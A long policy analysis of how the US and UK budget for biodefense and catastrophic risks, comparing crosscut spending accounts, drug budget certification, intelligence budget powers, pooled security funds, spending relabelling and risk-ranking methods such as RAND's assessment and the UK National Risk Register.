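To spend the $10 billion sensibly, Congress would need to know what each agency would buy first. ASPR helps a little by naming emerging respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections as the highest priorities, and the plan gives more to pandemic influenza than to any other single threat. The plan also lists $1.40 billion for anthrax, $2.26 billion for smallpox, $2.95 billion for Ebola and related viruses, and $22.46 billion for tools that work against several threats. Under each heading, the agencies describe what they will do with the full amount, but not what they would drop if they got half.

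Even a firm ranking of threats wouldn't settle how to divide the money. Influenza may be more dangerous than smallpox, but the last $100 million of a large influenza programme could achieve less than the first $100 million spent on a smallpox drug. ASPR shows only two levels of funding, flat and full. The office could learn more by asking each agency what it would add with 10% more money and with 50% more.

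Prashant Yadav, an expert on medical supplies at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a similar criticism in *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, an article from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP. He saw no cohesive plan in the budget and thought scattered responsibility made agencies compete with one another. He said somebody would have to make "some tough choices" if Congress provided less than the full amount.

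The most useful part of the plan is a table projecting what the stockpile would need to spend on products first bought by BARDA. BARDA often pays for the first purchases of a new drug or vaccine, and the stockpile then has to replace those supplies as they expire. Two such products moved to the stockpile in fiscal 2025, and up to eleven more will follow by 2029. The stockpile's yearly spending on these products would need to rise from $126 million in 2025 to $784 million in 2027 and $947 million in 2029. With flat funding, the stockpile would get $750 million a year, so from 2027 replacing these products would cost more than its entire budget.

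These estimates may need checking, because elsewhere ASPR puts the cost of moving and replacing the products at $854 million, while the table adds up to $2.8 billion over five years. But if the table is roughly right, Congress is paying to develop medicines that it hasn't arranged to keep in stock. Members can see this problem by comparing two budgets, both of which belong to ASPR. They could provide more for the stockpile or pay for fewer new products.

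### Looking for money that moved

There is no clear example of the strategy or the account causing a large shift of money from one department to another, although such a shift should be visible. The most likely candidates have other explanations or came to nothing. A strategy could still affect spending without leaving any public trace. For example, an official might cite it to win an argument inside the Agriculture Department.

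The strongest documented link between the 2022 strategy and funding is a request for $20 billion in mandatory funding in the President's fiscal 2024 budget. HHS's *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund* tied this request by name to the strategy and an earlier pandemic plan. The administration asked for $20 billion again the next year, including $10.5 billion for ASPR. But ASPR's *FY 2025 President's Request* shows that ASPR received none of the proposed pandemic money in fiscal 2023 or 2024. The administration had asked for $88.2 billion before the strategy existed, so publishing the strategy didn't lead to a bigger proposal. Fading memories of COVID-19 probably influenced the size of the request more than the strategy did.

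Regular funding rose for some biodefense programmes. The Alliance for Biosecurity welcomed increases in fiscal 2024 for BARDA, Project BioShield, pandemic influenza and the stockpile. These increases followed the 2022 strategy, but the recent pandemic and lobbying by drug companies could explain them just as well, and the Alliance didn't credit the strategy. All four programmes are in HHS, so the increases don't show that anybody moved money between departments.

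Agriculture is a better place to look for an effect of the account. George used OMB's crosscut to argue that the government neglects animal and plant health. She told Congress that in fiscal 2022 the Agriculture Department had about $700 million for biodefense and HHS had $8.4 billion. OMB's figures, including mandatory money, were slightly lower, at $656 million and $8.3 billion. In 2025 Congress directed another $233 million to animal disease programmes through fiscal 2030, but the Commission had already recommended two of those programmes in 2017, before there was a strategy or a crosscut. George could also have made her most striking comparison without a crosscut, because its figures come from ordinary appropriations. In fiscal 2025 the stockpile of veterinary supplies received $6.5 million, while the one for people received $980 million.

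BioWatch is a harder case for the reformers, because they had named it as a programme to replace or cut. George testified that it still runs on equipment from 2003 and costs more than $80 million a year. Workers collect its air samples by hand, usually once a day, and she thought hospitals would notice an attack long before the system confirmed it. Homeland Security spent seven years trying to replace it and gave up in 2024. BioWatch has outlasted two strategies and a crosscut. Its faults are well known, but George wrote that Congress will not end the programme until there is a replacement.

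A central office with control over the budget might have moved that $80 million to hospitals. But it would still have needed Congress's approval, and members who wouldn't close BioWatch for the Commission might also have refused the White House. The episode offers little evidence that better information is enough to change spending, and it doesn't show whether giving a central office more power would change it.

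COVID-19 makes the first strategy especially hard to judge. OMB staff expected departments to first use the joint guidance in their fiscal 2022 requests. Under the usual timetable, they would have written those requests in the autumn of 2020, during the pandemic. The Biden administration then took office and sent its own budget to Congress in May 2021. By October 2022 the Coordination Team no longer existed. The process never went through an ordinary budget year, so its failure to move money is weaker evidence against such a process than it first appears.

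The clearest changes in funding came in 2025 and 2026, and mostly went against what the strategies recommended. According to ASPR's figures, the President's request for fiscal 2026 would cut BARDA by 17% and the stockpile by 23%. Total countermeasure funding seems to hold steady at $6.7 billion only because the NIH figure, which may include the $1.69 billion of professional judgement, rises by $645 million. NIH has also reorganised its infectious disease institute, which no longer treats biodefense as a separate programme area. NIH warned that its numbers therefore overstate the relevant research.

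Other proposals would reorganise government offices. HHS planned to move some of ASPR's programmes into a new office, and the President proposed closing the Homeland Security office that runs BioWatch and giving its work to other parts of the department. George didn't mind losing that office, which she thought had achieved little. She objected to cutting programmes without considering what the country would still need, and wanted the administration to put some of the savings into biodefense programmes that work.

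These changes were part of a much wider effort to shrink and reorganise the government. Nothing suggests that officials chose them by comparing biodefense programmes. In theory, an official account would have been most useful at this point, because Congress could have seen the total cuts across every department. No public crosscut had appeared since January 2023, so the CSIS working group had to calculate its own total.

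George suggested something more modest to the subcommittee, a yearly report on what Homeland Security alone spends on biodefense. She thought the department could do this easily, since it should already be sending most of the information to OMB for the crosscut.

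## How central budget control has worked in other fields

In the United States, nobody outside the departments could make them change their biodefense budgets, so that record can't show what stronger control would achieve. Governments have given central officials more power over spending on other problems, including illegal drugs, intelligence and foreign conflicts. To compare these cases, it helps to ask what officials counted, who could change a department's request, and whether any money moved as a result. The weakest arrangement was a count of counterterrorism spending that gave nobody any new power.

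### Counting homeland security

In 1997, Congress first required OMB to report on counterterrorism spending. After the attacks of September 2001, a new law moved this reporting into the President's annual budget and narrowed it to homeland security, meaning work to detect, deter, protect against and respond to terrorist attacks inside the United States. OMB kept collecting figures on overseas counterterrorism spending, but its staff told GAO that they no longer checked them because the law didn't require OMB to report them.

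OMB mostly left agencies to decide what counted as counterterrorism spending. In 2006 GAO examined seven agencies that accounted for about 90% of the money requested for counterterrorism, and found that they used different methods, all of which relied on judgement. The agency that manages federal buildings had to decide how to classify fire alarms that could also warn staff to stay indoors during an attack. The Energy Department didn't count the cost of helping Russia turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel, although the work might keep the plutonium away from future terrorists. OMB worked out the Defense Department's figure itself, and neither OMB nor the department kept records that matched the money to particular budget accounts.

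OMB sometimes corrected how agencies classified their spending. The Coast Guard had been reporting its drug patrols and its enforcement of international fishing rules as homeland security, and OMB's *Analytical Perspectives* explains that OMB removed both from that category.

The count gave nobody a new way to change a department's request. OMB's examiners could already do that, and in preparing the fiscal 2003 budget they worked with a new White House homeland security office to set priorities. The early reports were due on 1 March but came out in late spring or summer, too late to help Congress do the same because much of the year's budget work was over. GAO also complained in 2002 that the reports' categories didn't match the accounts on which Congress votes, and that OMB had left out the analysis of duplication that the law required.

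Some of these faults could be fixed. According to GAO, Congress began receiving figures for homeland security and counterterrorism with the President's budget in February 2003. But OMB resisted a request to report obligations, the sums that agencies have committed through contracts and grants. GAO wanted this information because a programme with a lot of last year's money left may need less this year. OMB's staff doubted that reporting obligations would be worth the effort. Their database recorded obligations by each agency's ordinary activities, so agencies would have had to keep separate records for terrorism.

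Spending rose after the attacks, but by less than reported. GAO calculated that reported counterterrorism funds grew by 276% between fiscal 2001 and 2002. New money accounted for 170 percentage points of that increase, and the other 106 came from a wider definition that included work such as airport security.

The division of homeland security money changed much less than its total, judging by figures that the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, took from OMB's reports:

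| Purpose | Share in 2002 | Share in 2017 | Growth in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border and transport security | 42% | 43% | 121% |
| Protecting critical infrastructure | 30% | 30% | 113% |
| Emergency preparedness and response | 14% | 9% | 33% |
| Domestic counterterrorism | 11% | 8% | 59% |
| Defending against catastrophic threats | 2% | 9% | 958% |
| Intelligence and warning | under 1% | 1% | 318% |

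The share for catastrophic threats, which include biological and nuclear weapons, rose about fivefold, which is a real shift in priorities. The anthrax letters of 2001 explain this shift better than the spending count does, because they gave Congress an obvious reason to buy vaccines and drugs. The two largest shares barely changed in fifteen years. The original division may have been about right, but some agencies' spending also rose and fell with the total, as one would expect if officials were making few choices between programmes.

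Congress ended the count in 2017. OMB's *Cybersecurity Funding* records that the same provision then required a crosscut for cybersecurity instead. An account that depends on one clause in a budget law can disappear when legislators' priorities change.

### What nobody could reconstruct afterwards

The Stimson Center's *Counterterrorism Spending*, published in May 2018, estimated that the United States spent $2.8 trillion on counterterrorism from fiscal 2002 to 2017. The Pentagon's war and emergency funding made up 60% of this and homeland security 35%. Most of the rest was war-related spending by the State Department and USAID. The study group included former Pentagon budget officials and a former White House counterterrorism director.

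The group thought its total could be too high or too low. It left out most classified spending, because the government publishes no breakdown of the roughly $75 billion a year it spent on intelligence outside the war budget. It also left out equipment, such as drones, that the armed forces use for several purposes, and the regular budget of Special Operations Command, about $8 billion a year. Officials had built a database linking the national plan against terrorism to agencies' budgets, but it was also classified.

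Foreign aid was hard to classify even where the figures were public. The State Department drew on at least seven accounts for counterterrorism, each with a different legal purpose. Some of the money for arming foreign militaries went to fighting terrorist groups, but in some years the department left hundreds of millions of dollars of such aid out of its counterterrorism figures. The group counted only programmes created specifically for counterterrorism, which came to about $12 billion over the whole period. US aid over some seventeen years to war-torn and threatened countries, including Afghanistan and Iraq, was many times larger, and nobody could say how much of it was meant to stop terrorists.

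The study couldn't cover fiscal 2018 because OMB had stopped publishing the homeland security figures. The group criticised those figures but wanted Congress to restore the report and extend it to overseas spending. That seems right, because even a poor count kept for fifteen years gives analysts something to correct, and it is usually impossible to reconstruct records that agencies never made.

A member of the group wrote in Just Security's *The Unknown Cost of America's Counterterrorism Efforts* that the study also raised the question of whether the funding matched the strategy. A crosscut can help answer that, but someone who finds a mismatch then needs the power to correct it.

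### Certifying the drug budget

The White House's Office of National Drug Control Policy has a stronger power called *budget certification*. Under a 1988 law, as later amended, departments send the office their drug control requests before they go to OMB. The office compares each request with the national drug strategy and declares it adequate or inadequate. If a request is inadequate, the office tells the department in writing what to add, and the department must include the addition in its submission to OMB. Congress gets a copy. OMB and the President can still reject the addition, but they will know what the office asked for.

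Every drug control agency must also give the office a detailed account of what the agency spent by 1 February each year, according to the White House's *National Drug Control Budget 2026 Compliance Review Report* (2026). The homeland security count had nothing as thorough.

The White House drug office, ONDCP, is small for the budget it oversees. The White House's *2026 National Drug Control Strategy* (2026) describes a budget of $44 billion across 19 agencies, while ONDCP (2025) asked for 72 staff and $21.8 million for fiscal 2026. The drug budget comes to more than $600 million for each ONDCP employee, including those who don't work on budgets. The office presumably has to accept most of the agencies' figures without checking them.

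Those figures can be weak because drug control is only part of what many of these agencies do, so they estimate the percentage of their spending that goes to it, as agencies do for biodefense. Accountants who checked Customs and Border Protection's figures found that its managers couldn't document how they had divided drug money between stopping shipments and gathering intelligence, according to HSToday's *OIG*. The drug office therefore couldn't tell whether the division was accurate.

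Timing was another problem. GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* reported in 2011 that some agencies said the drug office's guidance and written reviews had arrived too late to influence their first drafts. Agencies generally found the process useful for identifying priorities, and the office planned to issue its documents earlier. A late review can still add a programme to a request, but it is much less likely to change how a department divides its money, because the department's own offices have usually finished bargaining by then.

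The best-known case of certification changing a department's budget request happened in 1997. Barry McCaffrey, director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy, refused to certify the Pentagon's drug-control request for fiscal 1999 and asked for another $141 million. After a public argument, the Pentagon agreed to add part of it. This is better evidence of central influence than anything in the biodefense record, since a department changed its request because an outsider objected.

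But McCaffrey had only made the Defense Department spend more of its own budget on drug control. He hadn't moved any money from soldiers to treatment clinics. The power to call budget requests inadequate is mainly a power to raise them. The director can tell a department to ask for more, but a department that already asks for too much will easily pass review. In the invented country with three departments, such an official could order Agriculture to request 20 million for animal testing instead of 10 million, but Agriculture would have to take the extra money from its other farm programmes. The official would also certify Defence's duplicate vaccine as adequate.

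Refusing certification is also awkward for a director who works for the President. A director who refuses is telling Congress that a cabinet colleague has neglected the President's strategy, and will need that colleague's help the following year. Directors have seldom refused. Private threats may have changed some budget requests without leaving any record, so the few public refusals probably understate the power's influence by an unknown amount.

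The Global Health Advocacy Incubator, a campaigning organisation, objects that the President's fiscal 2027 budget would cut the drug office by 95%, even though the law still requires the office to certify the drug budget. The cut may affect certification less than other work, because the office has also run grant programmes that cost many times more than its own staff. If the cut mostly moves or ends those grants, the staff who review budgets could stay.

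### The intelligence director's powers

The CSIS working group wanted its White House biodefense office to have budget powers like those of the Director of National Intelligence, a post Congress created in 2004 after the failure to prevent the September 2001 attacks. Until then, the head of the CIA was also responsible for coordinating the other intelligence agencies. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, he submitted their budgets together and could warn the President and Congress about gaps and duplication, but he couldn't influence what the agencies requested. This arrangement was roughly equivalent to OMB's biodefense crosscut with the addition of a named official who could object to the results.

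The 2004 law gave the new director the job of developing and determining the budget of the National Intelligence Program, which covers the CIA and the national work of agencies in several departments. The director issues guidance before the agencies write their requests, decides what goes into the single proposal for the President, and must approve any later move of money out of the program. The Defense Department runs a separate Military Intelligence Program, which funds intelligence that mainly serves the armed forces, and the director only takes part in developing it.

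This goes well beyond certification. The director can reduce one agency's request and increase another's in the same document, and so can choose both a new priority and what will pay for it, though Congress still has to agree.

The director has less control over the money once Congress has appropriated it. With OMB's approval, the director can transfer funds to a more important intelligence activity. But unless the department concerned consents, transfers from any one department or agency must stay below $150 million a year and below 5% of its money in the program. Congress appropriated $76.5 billion for the program in fiscal 2024, so $150 million is about 0.2% of the total. That could pay for an urgent project but wouldn't reorder a large agency's priorities.

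Much of the program's money is also in the defence budget, and the 2004 law protected the existing authority of department heads. A director who wants to cut one of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies may therefore have to persuade the Defense Secretary, who has a much larger staff and powerful allies in Congress. The director's power in practice probably depends a good deal on the President's support.

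The public can't tell how much money the director has moved, because the government publishes the program's yearly total but keeps the amounts for individual agencies and projects secret. The legal powers are strong enough that the director has very likely changed some priorities, but only a few members of Congress and officials can check the results. Outsiders who recommend copying the arrangement can't point to figures showing that it gave the country better intelligence.

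Intelligence also had an advantage that a wider catastrophic-risk budget would lack. Most of the program's agencies work full-time on intelligence, so an agency's whole budget can often go into the account, with no need to estimate the share spent on intelligence. Giving a central director control of a public health laboratory or a hospital grant is much harder, because a cut meant to remove duplicate biodefense work could also close a measles service.

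### A shared fund in Britain

British ministers have pooled money for conflict and security since 2001. The current version, the Integrated Security Fund, replaced the Conflict, Stability and Security Fund in April 2024. It continues its predecessor's work in unstable countries and also covers threats at home, such as cyberattacks. The fund has about £1 billion a year. Ministers on the National Security Council set its priorities, and departments propose projects and carry out the approved ones.

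A department that wants money from the fund has to persuade people outside the department. If a project in one country fails, officials can spend the money on a different department's project in another country without waiting for Parliament to pass a separate budget. This is the clearest power to move money in any of the four cases. But it covers only the fund, and the ordinary defence budget is more than fifty times as large. Some of the older fund was also committed in advance to paying Britain's share of United Nations peacekeeping.

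The strongest criticism came from Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which examined the older fund in 2017. The committee warned that departments might be using it as a "slush fund" for projects that were individually worthwhile but didn't together meet the needs of national security. It also found the fund too opaque for the committee to hold the government to account for the spending, and it wanted a single minister to take charge. Pooling the money had bypassed barriers between departments but hadn't ensured that anyone was choosing the most important projects.

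The Independent Commission for Aid Impact, the aid watchdog, reviewed the fund's aid projects in 2018 and gave them the second-lowest of its four ratings. It thought the fund could respond flexibly in dangerous places, but found serious weaknesses in how officials measured results. A board that did not know which projects had worked could move money quickly but might send it to the wrong place.

Part of the difficulty is that departments on a joint board need one another's votes. If the foreign ministry supports the defence ministry's project this year, it can expect support for its own next year, so the fund may end up divided much as if each department had received its own share. A pooled fund makes it legally easy to move money between departments, but someone with no project of their own still has to be willing to turn projects down.

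### When departments relabel what they already do

All these arrangements depend on labels such as "homeland security" or "drug control", and labels become unreliable once money or credit depends on them. An official who wants a larger budget can describe existing work as serving the new priority. This needn't be dishonest, since a new fence round a power station might protect it against terrorists even if the company planned the fence to keep out metal thieves.

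Suppose a transport ministry spends 1 billion a year on bridges. The government announces a target for national resilience, and the ministry relabels 300 million of its bridge spending as resilience spending because those bridges would help troops and ambulances in an emergency. Reported resilience spending rises by 300 million and reported spending on other bridges falls by the same amount, but the total is still 1 billion and the bridges are no stronger. Someone who sees only the resilience account would wrongly conclude that the government had done much more to improve resilience.

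The Stimson Center found that agencies had sometimes moved existing programmes into counterterrorism because it was a clear priority, and that OMB's vague guidance had tacitly encouraged them. It also found that a 2011 law had created a stronger motive by capping regular spending but exempting money for wars. Departments and Congress then began to put ordinary costs in the war budget. In 2016 the Pentagon acknowledged that about $30 billion of its war money was for needs that would outlast the wars or had nothing to do with them. The war request for fiscal 2017 included $3.4 billion for a larger US presence in Europe after Russia had invaded Ukraine.

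The study group counted all war money as counterterrorism spending, so its $2.8 trillion total includes some of the cost of deterring Russia. The group estimated that about $107 billion of the Pentagon's war and emergency money up to 2017 was for purposes other than war. That is only 6% of the Pentagon's part of the total, so the relabelling has little effect on the estimate for the whole period. It matters much more for single years such as 2017, when it accounted for $18 billion out of $82 billion, or more than a fifth.

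The drug office itself made the biggest changes to how spending was labelled in the drug budget. In 2003 it dropped many programmes from the account, including the cost of keeping drug offenders in federal prisons, arguing that they dealt with the consequences of drug use and didn't reduce it. The published total fell from about $19 billion to less than $12 billion. Because the change removed so much law enforcement spending, treatment and prevention appeared to receive a much larger share. Critics of the change included John Carnevale, who had earlier run the office's budget work.

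The office later restored most of what it had removed. Its budget for fiscal 2011 put federal drug spending in 2010 at $15.0 billion, and the next year's edition put spending in the same year at $25.9 billion. The difference of about $11 billion arose because the government changed which drug programmes it listed, not because it funded new ones.

Each definition had a reasonable argument behind it. Someone who wants to know what drugs cost the government should include prisons, while someone deciding how to reduce drug use may want to count only treatment and policing. But an official who controls both the definition and the strategy can make a budget appear to match the strategy without changing any spending, so central control doesn't prevent relabelling if the central office benefits from it.

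The same programme can be counted in several budgets at once. The Coast Guard's drug patrols belonged in the drug budget, and the homeland security total also included them until OMB took them out. Each figure might have been defensible alone, but adding them together would have counted the patrols twice.

### NATO's looser target

At its summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO gave its members a strong new reason to relabel spending. They agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035. At least 3.5% of GDP is for core defence, which NATO has counted under a common definition for decades. Up to 1.5% can go on broader activities, including protecting critical infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, supporting innovation and strengthening the defence industry.

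This broader category overlaps with catastrophic risk more than any of the American accounts do. Stockpiles, backup power and emergency hospitals could qualify. But almost every government already spends a lot on infrastructure and research, and the summit declaration did not define precisely which projects count. Governments submit their own plans, and NATO has no power to change a member's budget.

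In the same month, the British government said that it expected to spend 4.1% of GDP on national security in 2027, with 2.6% for core defence and 1.5% for resilience and security. The 1.5% would meet NATO's broader target in full, eight years early. It amounts to roughly £45 billion a year, and the government had announced no new resilience programmes anywhere near that size, so most of it must be existing or already planned spending.

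Some Italian politicians wanted to count a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily as defence spending, arguing that troops might need to cross it. The US ambassador to NATO publicly objected to this kind of accounting. It is hard to say which infrastructure should count, because NATO does need bridges that can carry tanks, and a railway in eastern Poland might do more for its defence than some weapons would.

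A government that adds up its resilience spending for the first time should include existing work, because otherwise it would have no baseline. But it shouldn't report that baseline as progress. NATO could reduce the confusion by asking each member to apply its chosen definition to the years before the summit as well. Readers could then tell whether Britain's 1.5% was, for example, a small rise from 1.4% in 2024 or a large one from 0.5%.

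### Which powers make a difference

These cases show most clearly that a central office needs to act before departments settle their requests. The early counterterrorism reports reached Congress too late in the year, and some drug agencies got their reviews after writing their first drafts. The intelligence director issues guidance first, so agencies have time to plan around it. An office without the power to give orders could have the same advantage if it had the figures by the spring.

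A central budget authority also needs some way to reduce a request. McCaffrey could make the Pentagon add money for drug control, but certification gave him no good way to take money from a weak programme and offer it to a better one. An official who can only ask for additions tends to produce a longer list of priorities. Moving money between departments seems to require the power to both cut and add funding, whether that power belongs to an intelligence director, a joint board or OMB.

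Even then, the legislature can undo the exchange. British officials can redirect a pooled fund because Parliament has already voted the money for a broad purpose, while the US intelligence director needs Congress to approve large changes. A President could probably give a White House office influence over budget requests for catastrophic risks without a new law. But Congress would have to give up some control to allow a fund that could move money from Defense to Agriculture mid-year. The British committee's complaints suggest that legislators should demand detailed reports in return.

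Finally, someone other than the people seeking credit should control the definition. OMB's removal of the Coast Guard's fishing patrols is a small but encouraging example. An auditor with some authority over definitions could have exposed the $11 billion difference in the drug budget immediately.

This judgement rests on a few cases, and the most powerful official among them works in secret. The cases are also easier than catastrophic risk in one important way, because people can often see whether the problem is getting better. The Global Health Advocacy Incubator cites provisional figures of 68,632 American overdose deaths in 2025, 15% fewer than the year before. The group credits years of federal investment in programmes such as treatment. Others might credit a change in the drug supply, but either way the deaths are counted every year.

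Terrorism is closer to catastrophic risk. Jihadist attacks killed about 100 people in the United States between the September 11 attacks and the Stimson Center's study, or around six a year. Some analysts see this as proof that the government wasted much of the $2.8 trillion, and others as a sign that the spending worked. The study group did not take a side, but said that better accounts would help settle the argument. Such accounts would help measure the cost, but not the number of attacks prevented.

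For severe pandemics and nuclear war, officials would learn very little from even a figure like six deaths a year, since nearly all the expected harm comes from events that haven't happened. A director of catastrophic risk could retire before any mistake came to light, whereas an intelligence director who neglects a region may be embarrassed by a coup there within a few years.

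## Whether different catastrophic risks can be ranked for funding

A spending account shows how much a government spends on each catastrophic risk, but not how large the risk is or what additional money would achieve. If a government spends $12 billion a year on pandemics and $50 million on solar storms, which can damage power grids, those figures don't show whether the next billion would do more good in a vaccine factory or in spare parts for the grid.

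The *marginal return* is the risk reduction from the next unit of spending. It can be far below the average return on past spending, because officials tend to fund the most useful measures first. Suppose the $12 billion has cut the yearly chance of a severe pandemic by 0.6 percentage points, an average of 0.05 points per billion. Another billion might cut it by only 0.01 points.

### What the next billion would buy

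For a programme that makes a disaster less likely, the formula is short:

yearly marginal benefit = fall in annual probability × loss avoided

For a programme that makes a disaster less damaging, the expected yearly benefit is the disaster's annual probability multiplied by the reduction in the loss. The government can then compare this benefit with the programme's yearly cost.

Suppose a severe pandemic and an extreme solar storm would each cost $20 trillion. If spending another $1 billion a year on pandemics lowers their annual probability by 0.01 percentage points, the expected benefit is $2 billion a year (0.0001 × $20 trillion), twice the cost. If spending the same amount on solar storms lowers their annual probability by 0.002 percentage points, the expected benefit is $0.4 billion a year, less than half the cost. The government should therefore spend the extra billion on pandemics,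 even though it already spends 240 times as much on them as on solar storms.

Extra money could easily do more good when spent on a well-funded risk than on a neglected one, for example if vaccine researchers have a long list of promising projects and engineers can think of little to do about solar storms. Low spending is a good reason to look at a risk, since the first few million may buy something cheap and valuable, but it doesn't prove that the risk should be funded next.

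As with poultry testing and nuclear safety, the ranking can change if the probabilities are wrong. A fall of 0.01 points means one fewer pandemic every 10,000 years on average, which nobody could measure. This is what the same $1 billion would be worth each year if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten:

| True fall in probability | Pandemics | Solar storms |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the estimate | $0.2 billion | $0.04 billion |
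| As estimated | $2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Ten times the estimate | $20 billion | $4 billion |

A fivefold error would make the two programmes equal in value, and experts often disagree by more than that about events that have never happened. If the engineers have underestimated the value of their solar storm programme tenfold and the pandemic estimate is right, theirs is the better choice. If the vaccine researchers have overestimated the value of their programme tenfold and the solar estimate is right, neither programme is worth the money.

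### What Congress asked for and what RAND could estimate

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which ordered an assessment of risks that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". As codified in the U.S. Code, the act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate the work with officials from across the government, including the Pentagon and NASA. They had to report to Congress within a year and must do so again every ten years, a long interval for updating estimates of the danger from AI.

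Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also analyse the most worrying threats one by one and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next decade. It doesn't have to include what the government spends on each threat, or what it would cost to reduce one.

The act also requires a strategy for responding to disasters, which Homeland Security must add to the plans that set out how federal departments work together in an emergency. The strategy has to cover people's basic needs, coordination with states and charities, household preparation, help from allies, and what to do if several kinds of infrastructure fail for a long time. It wouldn't help Congress choose between preventing pandemics and preventing nuclear war, because it deals with disasters that prevention has failed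 to stop. Under the original bill, a committee drawn from several agencies would also have judged, for each risk, whether the plans to keep the government running were adequate, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*.

RAND, an American research organisation, carried out the assessment for Homeland Security. The department published it at the end of October 2024, as Pielke noted in *Global Existential Risks* (2024), about ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covered six hazards and found very different kinds of evidence for them:

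| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid or comet | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that such eruptions happen, weaker on timing and global effects |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
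| Severe pandemic | No figure | Strong that natural pandemics will increase, little on laboratory accidents or engineered germs |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Someone could use the table to rank supervolcanoes above large asteroids, since a supereruption is more than 600 times as likely. But these are the two hazards for which the researchers expect the risk to stay the same or fall over the next decade. The risks that seem to be rising, which account for most of the arguments over funding, have the least certain estimates. Those for nuclear war range from close to zero to about 1.6% a year, which is equivalent to an 80% chance over a century.

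Even with good estimates, a hazard's rank depends on how it is defined. Asteroids have no single place in a ranking, because one that could destroy a city arrives about once a century and one that could devastate a country about once in 100,000 years.

Willis and colleagues didn't really try to rank the risks. One section of their report is titled "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". Their main chart places each hazard by how far its effects would spread and how good the evidence is, but has no axis for the size of the risk. They considered several kinds of harm that are hard to add together, including deaths, damaged ecosystems and unstable societies.

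Their list of possible remedies may be more useful for setting budgets. They knew of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, although people have proposed containing the erupted material with tents in the stratosphere. A government is probably right to spend almost nothing on preventing supereruptions, but it might still pay for better monitoring and evacuation plans.

Academics have been more willing to rank risks. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* compares solar flares, supervolcanoes, deadly pandemics and AI, and concludes that AI most likely poses the greatest danger. If that is right, it is a strong reason to look for good AI safety projects, but it doesn't show that the next billion spent on them would achieve more than a billion spent on vaccines.

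### Ninety-five risks on one chart

The British government compares many more risks than RAND did. The July 2026 edition of its National Risk Register, the public version of an internal assessment, covers 95, from pandemics to disruption of the criminal courts. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst case", which is the worst plausible version after they discard highly unlikely extremes. According to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this stops them from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

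Officials then score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2% and 5 means a chance above 25%, with the scores in between divided at 1% and 5%, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For impact, officials consider seven kinds of harm, such as deaths and injuries, economic damage and loss of essential services. They combine these into one score and ask outside experts to challenge it. They also rate their confidence in each score, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023).

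*Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from the BCI, a professional body for business continuity, calls a pandemic from an unknown germ and a failure of the water supply the most severe risks facing the country. Both score 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Water supply failure reached this position after further analysis found that it would disrupt essential services much more than officials had expected.

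The 2015 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* had separate charts for attacks and for accidents and natural hazards, and readers couldn't directly compare the scales. Putting everything on one chart was real progress, but the present chart would still be a poor guide to spending because its likelihood score covers two years for attacks and five years for other events. An attack with a 25% chance over two years can appear in the same column as an accident with a 5% chance over five years, though their yearly chances are about 13% and 1%.

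The scales also lose detail at the extremes, where catastrophic risks fall. Impact scores stop at 5, so a disaster fifty times as deadly as another can get the same score. A supereruption and a large asteroid strike would both score 1 for likelihood, although on RAND's figures the chance in any five years is about 0.03% for the supereruption and about 0.00005% for the asteroid strike.

A low score can also mean that earlier spending worked. The 2026 register no longer includes disruption to Russian gas supplies because Britain has reduced its reliance on them, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*.

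AI isn't on the chart as a separate risk because the government treats it as a chronic risk, like climate change, and uses a different method for risks that build up over years. Departments must still explain how AI could make sudden emergencies worse, for example by making cyberattacks faster. But a minister can't use the register to compare the danger from AI with the danger from a pandemic. The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool, and these compromises seem reasonable for planning.

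### A cost-benefit case for spending more

Another option is to assess whether a whole package of measures is worth its cost, without ranking the risks. Shulman and Thornley did this for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the kind of test that American agencies apply to safety regulations. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people and focused on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

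One comparison of these risks relied mostly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chances over the next century at 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the combined risk is about 17% for the century and 1.85% for a decade. An American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

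Their package includes prototype vaccines, a network that tests water for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. They expected it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They valued this cut as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
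2. Across 330 million people, this saves an average of 181,500 American lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Transportation Department uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Government analysts count later benefits for less. If the benefit arrives after ten years and loses 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The $7 million is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks, not on a judgment of what a person is worth. Economists work out such figures in several ways, for example by comparing wages in safe and dangerous jobs.

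The package easily passes on these assumptions, most of which are cautious. Shulman and Thornley thought a cut of 0.5 points was more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3% a year, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost.

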